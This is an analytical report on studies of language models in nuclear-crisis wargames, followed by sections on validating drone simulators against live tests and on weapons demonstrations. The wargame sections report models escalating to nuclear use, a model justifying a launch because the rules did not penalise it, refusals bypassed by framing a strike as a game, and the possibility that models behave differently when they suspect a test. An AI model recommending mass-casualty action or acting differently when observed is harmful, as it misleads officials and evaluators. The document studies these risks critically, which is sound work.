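Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army.

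Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility. In the second phase, it forecast the opponent's next action. In the decision phase, it announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match that intention. Both sides chose at the same time.

The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder with 30 rungs. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the starting positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, the first use of a nuclear weapon 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the rungs but not their scores.

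The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model appeared 14 times, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Highest rung reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more (nuclear signalling) | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| 450 or more ("tactical use") | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| 850 or more (strategic threat) | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
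| 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, which was 1,000 on the game's escalation ladder, although Payne writes in a few footnotes that it did. It reached 1,000 in two games because of an accident rule, which gave any action at 125 or above a 5 to 15% chance of moving one to three rungs up the ladder. In one game it had chosen 950, a final warning, and in the other 725, a set of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Only Gemini chose 1,000, and it did so once.

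The "tactical use" row may also overcount, because two of the rungs above 450 are only threats. At 850 a country threatens the enemy's cities, and at 950 it prepares to strike them. A model that jumped straight to 850 without firing anything would count as having used tactical weapons. Payne reports that three times in the tournament a country made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. His figure of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games is therefore an upper limit.

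The figure is also a rate per game, and each game contained many decisions. Of about 650 choices in total, Payne counts 28 at 450 or above, excluding those on the last turn of a game. Even if every last-turn choice were at that level, the share would be under 11%. The rate per game matters more to anyone who would have to live through the whole crisis, but it makes the models sound much quicker to use nuclear weapons than they were on a typical turn.

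The sample is also small. Claude's record of zero all-out wars in 14 games is compatible with a true rate as high as 23%, by the method used earlier for the 5–0 dogfights.

### What the game rewarded

After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had acted higher on the escalation ladder, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side won when it led by 5 points. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count in deciding the winner. In Claude's game against itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7, that side threatened the enemy's cities (850 on the ladder) while its opponent chose an action at 350, and won.

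No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give way. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a side that conceded would nearly always lose territory, and the models were shown the territory score. Several scenario descriptions also included warnings that backing down would bring a cascade of defections or new challenges. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models would behave in a crisis where a concession might bring peace.

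GPT-5.2 appeared to play very differently under a deadline. It lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175 to 900. But the games with deadlines also had more dire scenarios. One told the players that their opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out war in that scenario. Another told the players that defeat meant the end of their government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

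The rules didn't fully determine the results, though. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going above 125, while Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a game of 16 turns. Since both games had the same rules and story, the difference probably comes from the models, which is useful evidence about how they behave in games.

### One model in three experiments

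Two other studies from 2026 tested GPT-5.2 as an adviser. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models recommended an action to a named country and answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the choices were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

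Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a contest over a fictional resource. Each model advised Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons. In the instructions, Touchent wrote that Alpha's leaders expected to win and that nobody could retaliate, but didn't mention civilians. In one version Alpha was losing badly, in another the sides were level, and in the third Alpha was so far ahead that it would win without firing.

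| Study | Opponent | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Nuclear-armed | Reached 450 or more in 9 of 14 appearances, and never chose all-out war |
| Jensen and colleagues | Varied by scenario | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers on escalation |
| Touchent | Unable to retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

A nuclear launch rate describes a model in a particular scenario and has little meaning for the model alone. GPT-5.2's rate ranges from under 2% to nearly 100% across these studies, so someone who had read only one could call it restrained or recklessly violent. The units differ, since one row is a count of appearances in a game and the others are counts of single answers, but that can't explain so wide a range. The scenarios differed far more. Touchent removed retaliation, set victory as the goal and left out the harm to people, so a launch scored well on every goal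 the model had been given.

### Small changes in wording

Some changes that should hardly matter also have large effects. Touchent gave the models the same instructions in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

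A further test separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. Given a question in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent thinks that Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries more moral weight, and Claude's reasoning did contain more moral vocabulary in Japanese. The English result is stranger, because telling the model to reason in the language of the question more than doubled the launch rate from the 40% seen without any instruction about reasoning.

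In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested ways to make a model escalate less. They reran the calm scenario from Rivera's wargame with a small model, Mistral 7B. Telling the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%. This instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero cut the score by 48%. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

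The effects in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark were smaller. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Nuclear recommendations, including threats, rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 8 percentage points at most. Averaging over dozens of scenarios probably makes a benchmark less sensitive than a single story like Touchent's. The country made more difference than the added sentences. Averaged over the models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

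Sensitivity to prompt wording is a minor problem for claims about how a language model behaves in a wargame, provided that the researchers publish the prompt. It is a much bigger problem for claims about what the model would advise in a real crisis, because nobody knows how an official would phrase the question.

### A fixed list of actions

In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, the models could recommend only the five listed options, two of which were nuclear. Random choice would produce a nuclear recommendation 40% of the time, while the models made one in 8% to 23% of their answers. A longer list with more kinds of diplomacy might have lowered those rates.

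To test whether the list of answers distorted the results, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and proposed alternatives. Most of the alternatives, on escalation and the other subjects, were close to a listed option, usually with conditions attached. The list therefore seems to have distorted the escalation results only moderately.

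Limiting the models to fixed options distorted the results more on arms control, where they could only cooperate or not. In 14 of 24 answers, the models rejected both options and proposed cooperation with conditions. Two models had declined to cooperate about 70% of the time in the main test, which probably overstates how opposed to arms control they would be if they could bargain.

### Asking again

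Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In the benchmark, all five answers to the same question agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. A rate this low is compatible with fairly consistent answers, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would produce five identical answers only $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$ of the time.

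But some of the disagreements were serious. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11%, its answers ranged from a nuclear option to no escalation at all. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates of nuclear recommendations, and 78% of those were on questions where it also gave non-nuclear answers.

Researchers can account for variation between runs by running a game many times and reporting the spread. Rivera and colleagues ran each condition ten times, and in some runs escalation rose by more than half in a single turn. Payne played most matches only once, so another tournament with the same models could produce a different ranking.

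An official who asks a model a question once sees only one of its possible answers. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time. If two officials each ask it the same question, there is a 32% chance that only one will get that recommendation. An official who wants support for a nuclear threat can ask five times and has a 67% chance of getting it at least once.

### Knowing that it is a game

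A model may choose differently in a wargame than in a real crisis because nobody dies in the game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet was especially likely to refuse the direct question, but it launched in up to 97% of English runs of the game. In one Japanese run, GPT-5.2 justified a launch partly by noting that the rules did not penalize it. It read the rules correctly, but its choice is weak evidence of what it would recommend if millions of lives were at stake.

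Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by telling the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and not mentioning a simulation. But the countries were named after colours, and a model trained on text about wargames might well have recognised the scenario as one.

A model that suspects it is being tested could behave more cautiously than usual to look safe, or more violently because nothing is at stake. None of these experiments was designed to measure this effect, so even the direction of the error is unknown. A better test would present the same crisis once as a game and once as an ordinary request in the software government staff use every day, then compare the answers. The model might still recognise the second version as a test.

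Human players also know they are in a game. The experts in Lamparth's study faced no real consequences for firing on simulated Chinese boats. Their choices are a better guide to how human leaders would act than a model's choices are, but they still come from a simulation.

### Advice to officials

The benchmark and Touchent's experiment come closest to how a government might use a language model, because the model makes a recommendation and someone else decides. But the model gives only one answer, whereas a real adviser in a conversation could ask for more intelligence, suggest a private message to the other side or revise its advice after an objection. Jensen and colleagues point out that a deployed system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the models they tested.

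The official's response to the advice matters as much. A minister might ignore a reckless recommendation, or might be persuaded by the confident explanation that comes with it. None of these studies measured that response. An uplift study, like those proposed for military planning, could record whether a model's advice changed officials' decisions, though still only in a game.

### Standing in for human leaders

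A model that behaved like a foreign leader would be valuable to planners, who could play against it as often as they liked, but the evidence is weakest for this use. In Lamparth's study, the only one of these experiments with a human comparison group, the two newer models differed significantly from the experts on more than half of the actions. The simulated players also lacked personalities, in that describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

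Lamparth and colleagues reported mixed differences between the models and the experts, although Payne describes their study as finding the models significantly more aggressive. On the first move, the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. There was no clear pattern on the second move.

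In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute used ChatGPT to play Russia in a wargame against 15 officers and defence attachés from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The model wrote its own moves rather than choosing from a fixed list. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor.

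The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of this realistic, especially the preference for actions that Russia could deny. But they found the model too calm. It never made a nuclear threat or a wild gesture, and one expert noted that the Kremlin isn't always logical and measured. The model also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy.

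Wolfe traces the calm partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation. In Payne's tournament, where the rules rewarded the side that escalated further, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game. The two studies used different models, but in both, the models roughly followed the incentives they were given. An analyst therefore can't correct for a general tendency of language models to be too violent or too mild, because the error can go either way.

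Expert approval is also a limited test. The reviewers could judge whether a move looked Russian, but no Russian officials played the same crisis for comparison. Wolfe concedes that such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate. A model trained on books and articles about Russia may be good at producing moves that seem plausible to people who have read the same material.

Payne's comparison with theories of international relations has a similar weakness. According to one theory, a rising power will act before its window of opportunity closes, and he found this reasoning in every game about a shift in power. But in one of them, Claude explained its move by saying that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so at least some of the support for the theory came from the prompt.

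Historical evidence can't settle the question either. No country has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, which suggests that leaders are far more reluctant to do so than Payne's models. Payne writes that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that the world may have been lucky in the few crises it has had. His tournament can't distinguish between these explanations. As with older combat models, a game like this is better for exploration than for prediction. For example, Payne's models could tell their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but none did, which might prompt planners to ask what happens when neither side admits to an accident.

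### Whether unstable answers are a reason for caution

Elbaum and Panter cite their simple remedies for escalation to argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They say governments will use the models anyway, so it is more helpful to show users how to control them. Their experiment does show that a high escalation score can be lowered.

The same experiment can support the opposite conclusion. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation, an official who omits them could more than double it, perhaps without ever knowing. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the game doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that escalates less isn't necessarily a better adviser.

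Jensen and colleagues argue that answers which change when the question is repeated are not a sound basis for high-stakes decisions. This argument is strong because it doesn't require the games to resemble a real crisis. A government that wants to rely on a model has to show that the model will behave acceptably in conditions it has never met. An unrealistic game can't show this, but it can reveal that the assurance is missing, which is reason enough for a government not to rely on the model.

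Human advisers also disagree with one another and change their minds, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to show whether experts would be more consistent. They also wrote the scenarios to be ambiguous, so some variation is reasonable when two options are about equally good. That justifies switching between threatening and using conventional force, but it is a much weaker justification for recommending a nuclear option in one run and no escalation in another, as a model did on some questions. More detailed information might make a model more consistent in a real crisis, but that would need evidence too.

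Making a model's output less random doesn't solve the problem, because the model will repeat a bad answer as readily as a good one, and a small change in the prompt's wording can still produce a different answer. In the benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

Anyone testing a language model before using it will need far more than five runs per question. If a model recommends a nuclear strike 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that it won't do so in any of five runs. As with an equally rare drone fault, about 60 runs would probably reveal the problem, but only for the wording the testers used.

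## How to estimate combat performance from simulated results

Someone deciding whether to rely on a military AI system usually has many results from simulation, a few from live tests, and few or none from combat. The public evidence on the main AI cases so far is incomplete.

| Task | Simulated or trial result | Later result | Main cause of the difference | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfighting | 5–0 against a human pilot in simulation | Safe live dogfights, after test pilots rejected some behaviour | A score that ignored danger to the aircraft | Live win rate |
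| Dodging missiles | Agents learned in varied simulations | The X-62A mostly flew as predicted | Little difference reported | Survival against real missiles |
| HX-2 strikes | 17 hits in 17 launches on a range | 5 hits in 14 deployments at the front | Hardware faults, perhaps missing software | Whether both used the same version |
| Steering drone boats | No figure published | More than a dozen of 30 idled in an exercise | One shared software fault | Why earlier tests missed it |
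| Recognising targets (Maven) | 70% success in Afghanistan | 30% in the Philippines | A different background | Accuracy in the war with Iran |
| Planning attacks | About 400 times faster than staff | None published | Speed doesn't measure whether a plan works | Share of plans that would work |
| Advising in a nuclear crisis | GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2% to 100% of answers | None | The games' rules and wording | Advice in a real crisis |

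No row gives simulated, live and combat figures for the same version of a system, so outsiders can't calculate both gaps for any system. The HX-2 and Maven rows compare two real settings, so they provide no evidence about simulators.

Simulation predicted the X-62A's motion best. The physics of flight is well understood, the jet did the same task in the air as in the simulator, and no enemy was trying to make the prediction fail. Predictions were worse when the task or surroundings changed, or when the score left out something that mattered. The effect of an enemy who adapts has hardly been tested fairly, because several of these systems failed for ordinary technical reasons first.

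### Drone racing

Racing drones come close to meeting all three conditions, and AI that learned mostly in simulation has beaten champion pilots. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small drone that flew a known 75-metre course using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and beat their best time by half a second.

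A drone's control program learned to race in 50 minutes of computing on one workstation. Engineers then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system measured its position. They added the differences between real and simulated flight to the simulator and trained the program a little more. Three rival methods without this correction, including one that used domain randomisation, couldn't complete a single lap in simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or noisy sensor data.

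Motion capture is a luxury that a battlefield doesn't offer. A racing drone described in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it. (The opponents differed too, so the equipment may not explain the whole change.)

The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a drone from Delft University of Technology still beat three human world champions in a row. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the best human time in the knockout races was 19.14 seconds. None of the three champions recorded a finishing time against it, and neither drone recorded one in the final.

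The Delft team used domain randomisation, and its simulator predicted real lap times closely but was worse at predicting crashes. Every version of the controller finished roughly 90% of its simulated runs, but the version that won the time trial finished only five of its seven real flights. In both crashes, hard manoeuvres overloaded the accelerometer and the drone lost track of where it was. The simulator didn't accurately model errors in the drone's position estimate. A strike drone's simulator could likewise predict the flight time to a target accurately but give the wrong probability of arriving.

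Swift and the Delft drone both collided with opponents that were only trying to win a race. Swift did not account for the other drone, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with it. The Delft drone couldn't detect other drones, and in a separate race among four AI drones, it flew into another team's drone and came third.

### Paired testing

The 50-second correction to Swift's simulator resembles a small-scale version of the cycle of predicting, testing and correcting in the Pentagon's validation rules. To apply that cycle to a weapon, testers set the simulator to the conditions of each planned live trial and record the chance of success it predicts before the trial begins. They need new trials to check each correction.

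A single shot either hits or misses, so it can't show whether a predicted 60% chance of a hit was right. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes two checks for a whole set of predictions. Calibration measures whether events happen as often as predicted, so that 20 shots with a predicted 40% chance of hitting produce about eight hits. Discrimination measures whether the shots that hit had higher predicted chances than the shots that missed.

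The guidebook includes an invented set of 23 results. One of the three with a predicted success rate of 30% was a success (33%), as were eight of the 14 with a prediction of 60% (57%) and five of the six with a prediction of 90% (83%). The actual rates are close to the predicted ones, so the calibration is good. When each success is paired with each failure, the success had the higher prediction in 56 of the 126 pairs, the lower in 15 and the same in 55. Discrimination is modest, mostly because so many of the predictions were 60%. Such a simulator would be adequate for estimating how many drones to buy, but it wouldn't help much in deciding which attacks to call off.

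The Brier score combines both checks. If $p_i$ is the predicted chance of a hit on shot $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the score over $n$ shots is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the guidebook treats anything above 0.25 as no better than flipping a coin. A reliable weapon makes that threshold very easy to meet. If a drone hits 95% of the time, predicting a 95% chance of a hit for every shot scores about 0.05 without a simulator. A simulator is useful for predicting individual shots only if it beats that kind of simple guess.

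Live shots are often very scarce. IDA (2015), a research institute that supports the Pentagon's testing office, describes a Navy simulator of missile raids on ships that can repeat an event tens or hundreds of times, for comparison with a few live results. Fisher's combined probability test, a standard method for this comparison, first calculates how unusual each live result would be if the simulator were right. Suppose three independent live shots each give a result so poor that the simulator produces one as bad only 10% of the time. One such result would be weak evidence against the simulator, but the test gives only about a 3% chance of three results this surprising overall if the simulator were right, which is good reason to doubt it. *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data* (Metts and Miller, 2023) uses a different test, which compares statistical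 models fitted to live and simulated torpedo shots.

An inaccurate simulator can easily pass such tests because they include too few live shots to reveal its errors. Suppose the predicted hit rate is 90% and the true rate is 70%. With five live shots, testers who want at most a 5% risk of rejecting a correct simulator can reject this one only if two or fewer shots hit. That will happen 16% of the time, so they will usually miss the 20-point error.

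Paired trials can also improve the estimate. Suppose a simulator gives an average hit rate of 80% over 1,000 scenarios, and testers pick 40 of them at random to fly for real. The simulator's average for those 40 is 85%, so they are slightly easier than average, and the real hit rate is 70%. The simulator was 15 points too high on those 40, so the testers subtract 15 from 80 and estimate 65% for the full set, instead of the 70% they would have estimated from the live trials alone.

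Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this on a robot arm that picks up objects, with 60 paired trials. The method saved over 25% of the real trials needed for the same precision when the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, over 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was about zero. Their main method stopped improving within 5,000 extra simulated trials, because the remaining uncertainty came from the differences between simulation and reality in the 60 pairs.

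Cutting live trials by a quarter is useful when each one destroys a drone, but testers still have to run the other three quarters. The method also requires the live trials to be a random sample of the conditions that matter, which testers can draw for a test range but not for a future war.

### Ranking systems

A buyer choosing between two drones may not need accurate hit rates. If a simulator underestimates both hit rates by 10 percentage points, the better drone still ranks higher. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates for three robot-control programs were mostly 7 to 14 points below the real rates, yet the simulator ranked the programs correctly on both tasks. This is encouraging but could be luck, since a random ranking of three programs is correct one time in six.

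To check a simulator's rankings, testers run several systems in simulation and in live trials, then compare the two orders. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of systems and $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

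*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot-control programs in three simulators and on a real robot arm. The simulators' average rank correlations with reality were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. Even a correlation of 0.70 allows a serious mistake. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, the best simulator had that correlation and ranked the top two programs correctly, but it put the program that did worst on the real arm in third place. Some of the disagreement may have come from chance variation in the real trials. Each program had only about 45 of them for each type of change, so two programs 10 points apart would come out in the wrong order roughly one time in six.

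Rank correlation also penalizes a minor mistake as much as a serious one. Suppose three drones have live hit rates of 80%, 75% and 30%. A simulator that swaps the first two and a simulator that swaps the last two both have a rank correlation of 0.5, but only the second could lead a buyer to choose a much worse drone over a good one. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes a measure that weights each mistake by the real difference in performance. For each system, it takes the largest real difference between that system and any other the simulator misordered it with, then averages these values across all systems. The first simulator scores about 3 percentage points and the second scores 30. A perfect ranking scores 0.

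Simulated tests can rank systems wrongly when some of them exploit simulator errors, as described earlier. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine navigation programs in a real room and in a simulation built from a scan of it. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, largely because some programs had learned to slide along walls in the simulator, while the real robot stopped when it hit one. The researchers raised the correlation to 0.84 by choosing simulator settings that maximised it, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new programs.

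Testers can also check whether systems fail in the simulator for the same reasons they fail in reality. In *A Practical Recipe*, the simulators that ranked programs more accurately also came closer to showing which changes hurt the real robot's performance most, though three simulators are too few to establish a rule. For drones, testers could compare the effects of jamming, darkness and camouflage in the same way. They need to include the enemy's countermeasures when they rank systems, because jamming can make a drone that depends on a remote server perform worse than a cruder one that carries its own software.

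### How much a simulated shot should count

Suppose a strike drone hits its target in 900 of 1,000 simulated shots and 5 of 14 live ones. These numbers are hypothetical, though the live results match the HX-2's early record at the front. Pooling the results gives 905 hits in 1,014 shots, or 89%, but treats a simulated shot as equal to a live one. Using only the live shots gives 36%, but discards any accurate information from the simulation.

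The power prior is a compromise, which statisticians developed for combining old data with new. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) traces it to Ibrahim and Chen in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data for each possible hit rate $\theta$, to a power $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{all data}) \;\propto\; L(\theta \mid \text{live})\; L(\theta \mid \text{simulated})^{w}\; \pi_0(\theta).$$

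The last term, $\pi_0$, is the belief about the hit rate before any data. With a uniform prior, which makes every hit rate from 0 to 100% equally likely at the start, the arithmetic is easy. The prior acts like one extra hit and one extra miss, and each simulated shot counts as $w$ of a live shot. The average estimate is

$$\frac{1+5+900w}{2+14+1000w}.$$

| Weight $w$ | Simulation counts as | Estimated hit rate | 95% interval |
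|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 live shots | 89% | 87–91% |
| 0.01 | 10 live shots | 58% | 39–76% |
| 0 | Nothing | 38% | 16–62% |

A buyer could defend any figure from 38% to 89% by choosing the weight. The highest figure has the narrowest interval, but that precision is false, because if the true hit rate were 89%, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 would be about three in a million.

The weight should reflect how well the simulator has predicted live shots, and the live results here are already evidence against the simulator. Without the simulation, the uniform prior gives every number of hits from 0 to 14 the same probability, about 6.7%. A weight of 0.01, which counts the simulation as ten live shots, lowers the probability of the observed five hits to about 0.45%. The observed result is therefore about 15 times as probable when the simulation is ignored as when it has a weight of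 0.01. A larger weight would need other justification, such as evidence that a broken catapult caused the misses and that engineers have since replaced it.

Analysts can calculate the weight from the data. *ANPP* (2024) mentions several methods that adjust it according to how well the old and new data agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) describes another that treats the weight as unknown and estimates it along with the other unknowns. As the paper's title indicates, this method discounts the old data somewhat even when the two sets of data agree. None of these methods can find the right weight without live data to compare with the simulation.

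It is safer to agree on how many live shots the whole simulation counts as than on a weight for each simulated shot. With $w$ fixed at 0.01, a company could run 100,000 simulated shots instead of 1,000, and they would count as 1,000 live shots. The estimate would rise back to 89% even though nobody had learned anything new about the drone.

### Why test data age

A live result reflects the enemy's defenses at the time. If a drone hits 80% of its targets in March, the enemy has a strong reason to find out why and build a jammer, spread out its vehicles or park decoys among them. The March figure may be wrong by September, even if it came from an honest count of real shots. Enemies will put more effort into defeating weapons that do more damage, so a high hit rate is a reason to expect the rate to change.

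Analysts can discount old live data in the same way as simulated data. Suppose a drone hit in 40 of 50 attacks six months ago and in 4 of 10 this month. With a uniform prior, weighting all 60 attacks equally gives an estimate of 73%, and using only this month's gives 42%. If data lose half their weight every three months, the old attacks count as 10 hits in 12.5 attacks, and the estimate is 61%. But steady decay is only a convenient assumption, because an enemy might change nothing for a year and then introduce a jammer that makes all the old data useless within a week.

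Some test data goes out of date faster than the rest. Launches from years ago may still be good evidence about a catapult if nobody has redesigned it, while last month's evidence about a radio link may already be out of date. The Department of Defense's manual on validating simulations allows testers with little live data to check a model's parts separately, along with the connections between them. That would let testers keep using the old launch data and use scarce live trials to test jamming. The connections matter because, for example, a jammer may force the crew to fly lower, where the camera covers less ground.

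One remedy is to keep testing after the system reaches the front. The same manual lists combat as a source of live data, and Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports growing military interest in real-time battlefield learning for drones. Crews can record a new kind of jamming, and engineers can then add it to the simulator and retrain the software for the next drones.

How much updates help depends on how quickly they arrive. Suppose the enemy introduces a new jammer every 60 days, and each one cuts a drone's hit rate from 70% to 30% until engineers update the drone. If the update takes 20 days, the hit rate averages about 57%. If it takes 60 days or more, the rate stays at 30%, because the enemy has already replaced the jammer that the update was designed to defeat. The 90-day cycle that the Army used to improve Maven in exercises would be too slow against such an enemy.

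Combat records are also incomplete, mainly for the attacks that would reveal the most about jamming, because jamming cuts the drones' video links. Suppose crews launch 100 drones, and 40 lose their video link before the end of the flight. Of the other 60, 45 hit. The recorded hit rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 40 unseen drones hit. A second drone can film some of the results, if it survives.

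Crews also choose when to fly and what to attack, which can make a new version look better or worse than it is. If they have enough drones, they could randomly assign the old and new versions to similar missions. Each update still leaves fewer flights by the current version to measure, so a system that changes every week may never fly enough missions between updates for a precise estimate of its hit rate.

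Field testing can't supply data about an enemy before the fighting starts. A country at peace can test its drones against its own jammers or learn from another country's war, but its most likely opponent may keep its best countermeasures switched off until it needs them. In that case, the estimate will be least reliable in the first days of a war, when commanders most depend on it.

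## How demonstrations influence weapons purchases

Governments usually commit money to a weapon years before they have enough evidence to estimate how it will perform in combat. Demonstrations fill part of that gap by letting officials and legislators watch a new technology work. It is hard to show that a particular demonstration led to a purchase, because officials rarely say what changed their minds and sometimes had already decided before the demonstration.

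### From the dogfights to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

If the AI dogfights led to a purchase, it was most likely CCA, the programme for uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, the Air Force Secretary until January 2025, championed both, but the dates rule out the simplest explanation of how the dogfights could have led to CCA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | AI agents first fly the X-62A |
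| March 2023 | Kendall announces a planning figure of 1,000 CCA |
| September 2023 | The X-62A first dogfights a crewed F-16 |
| March 2024 | The Air Force's five-year spending plan for CCA rises from about $6 billion to about $9 billion |
| April 2024 | The Air Force reveals the dogfights and, a week later, picks Anduril and General Atomics to build the first CCA |
| May 2024 | Kendall flies in the X-62A |
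| August and October 2025 | The two companies' prototypes make their first flights |

Kendall announced the figure of 1,000 drones six months before the first live dogfight. He based it on the size of the crewed fleet, with two drones for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s, not on a test result. The simulated dogfights of 2020 and the first X-62A flights came before the announcement and may have made the plan seem feasible, but this is an inference from the timing.

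The budget increase is also ambiguous. The second five-year plan dropped an early, cheap year of the programme and added a later, more expensive one, which would have raised the total even if planned spending for each year had stayed the same.

Success in the dogfights didn't lead to aircraft contracts either. Anduril and General Atomics, which won the contracts, were not among the eight AlphaDogfight teams, while Lockheed Martin, which came second, competed to build the first CCA and lost. The demonstrations are more closely linked to the choice of software suppliers, which the Air Force made separately. Shield AI, which owns the winning AlphaDogfight team, supplies the software that flies missions on Anduril's jet. Its flights on the X-62A may well have helped it win that work. But RTX, which supplies the software for General Atomics' jet, had no agent on the first X-62A flights, so taking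 part in those tests wasn't essential.

The best-documented link between the demonstrations and the budget is that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told senators at an April 2024 hearing on the Air Force's budget that he planned to fly in an F-16 under AI control. After the flight on 2 May, he told the Associated Press that not having such technology would be a security risk, and that he would trust it to decide whether to launch weapons.

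According to the U.S. Air Force, the agents responded to a simulated threat, and neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls. This is rather weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with weapons. If an agent made a fatal mistake in one flight out of 100, a visitor would still have a 99% chance of seeing a flight without one. The Air Force had announced its choice of contractors the week before, so the flight can't have influenced that choice.

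### What companies and governments publish

A company that releases only its successful tests can make a bad weapon look much like a good one. Suppose a good drone hits 80% of the time and a bad one hits 20% of the time, and a buyer initially thinks each is equally likely. If the company announces a single attempt in advance and the drone hits, the chance that it is the good one rises to 80%. If the company films ten attempts and releases one hit, the chance is only about 53%, because even the bad drone has an 89% chance of hitting at least once in ten attempts.

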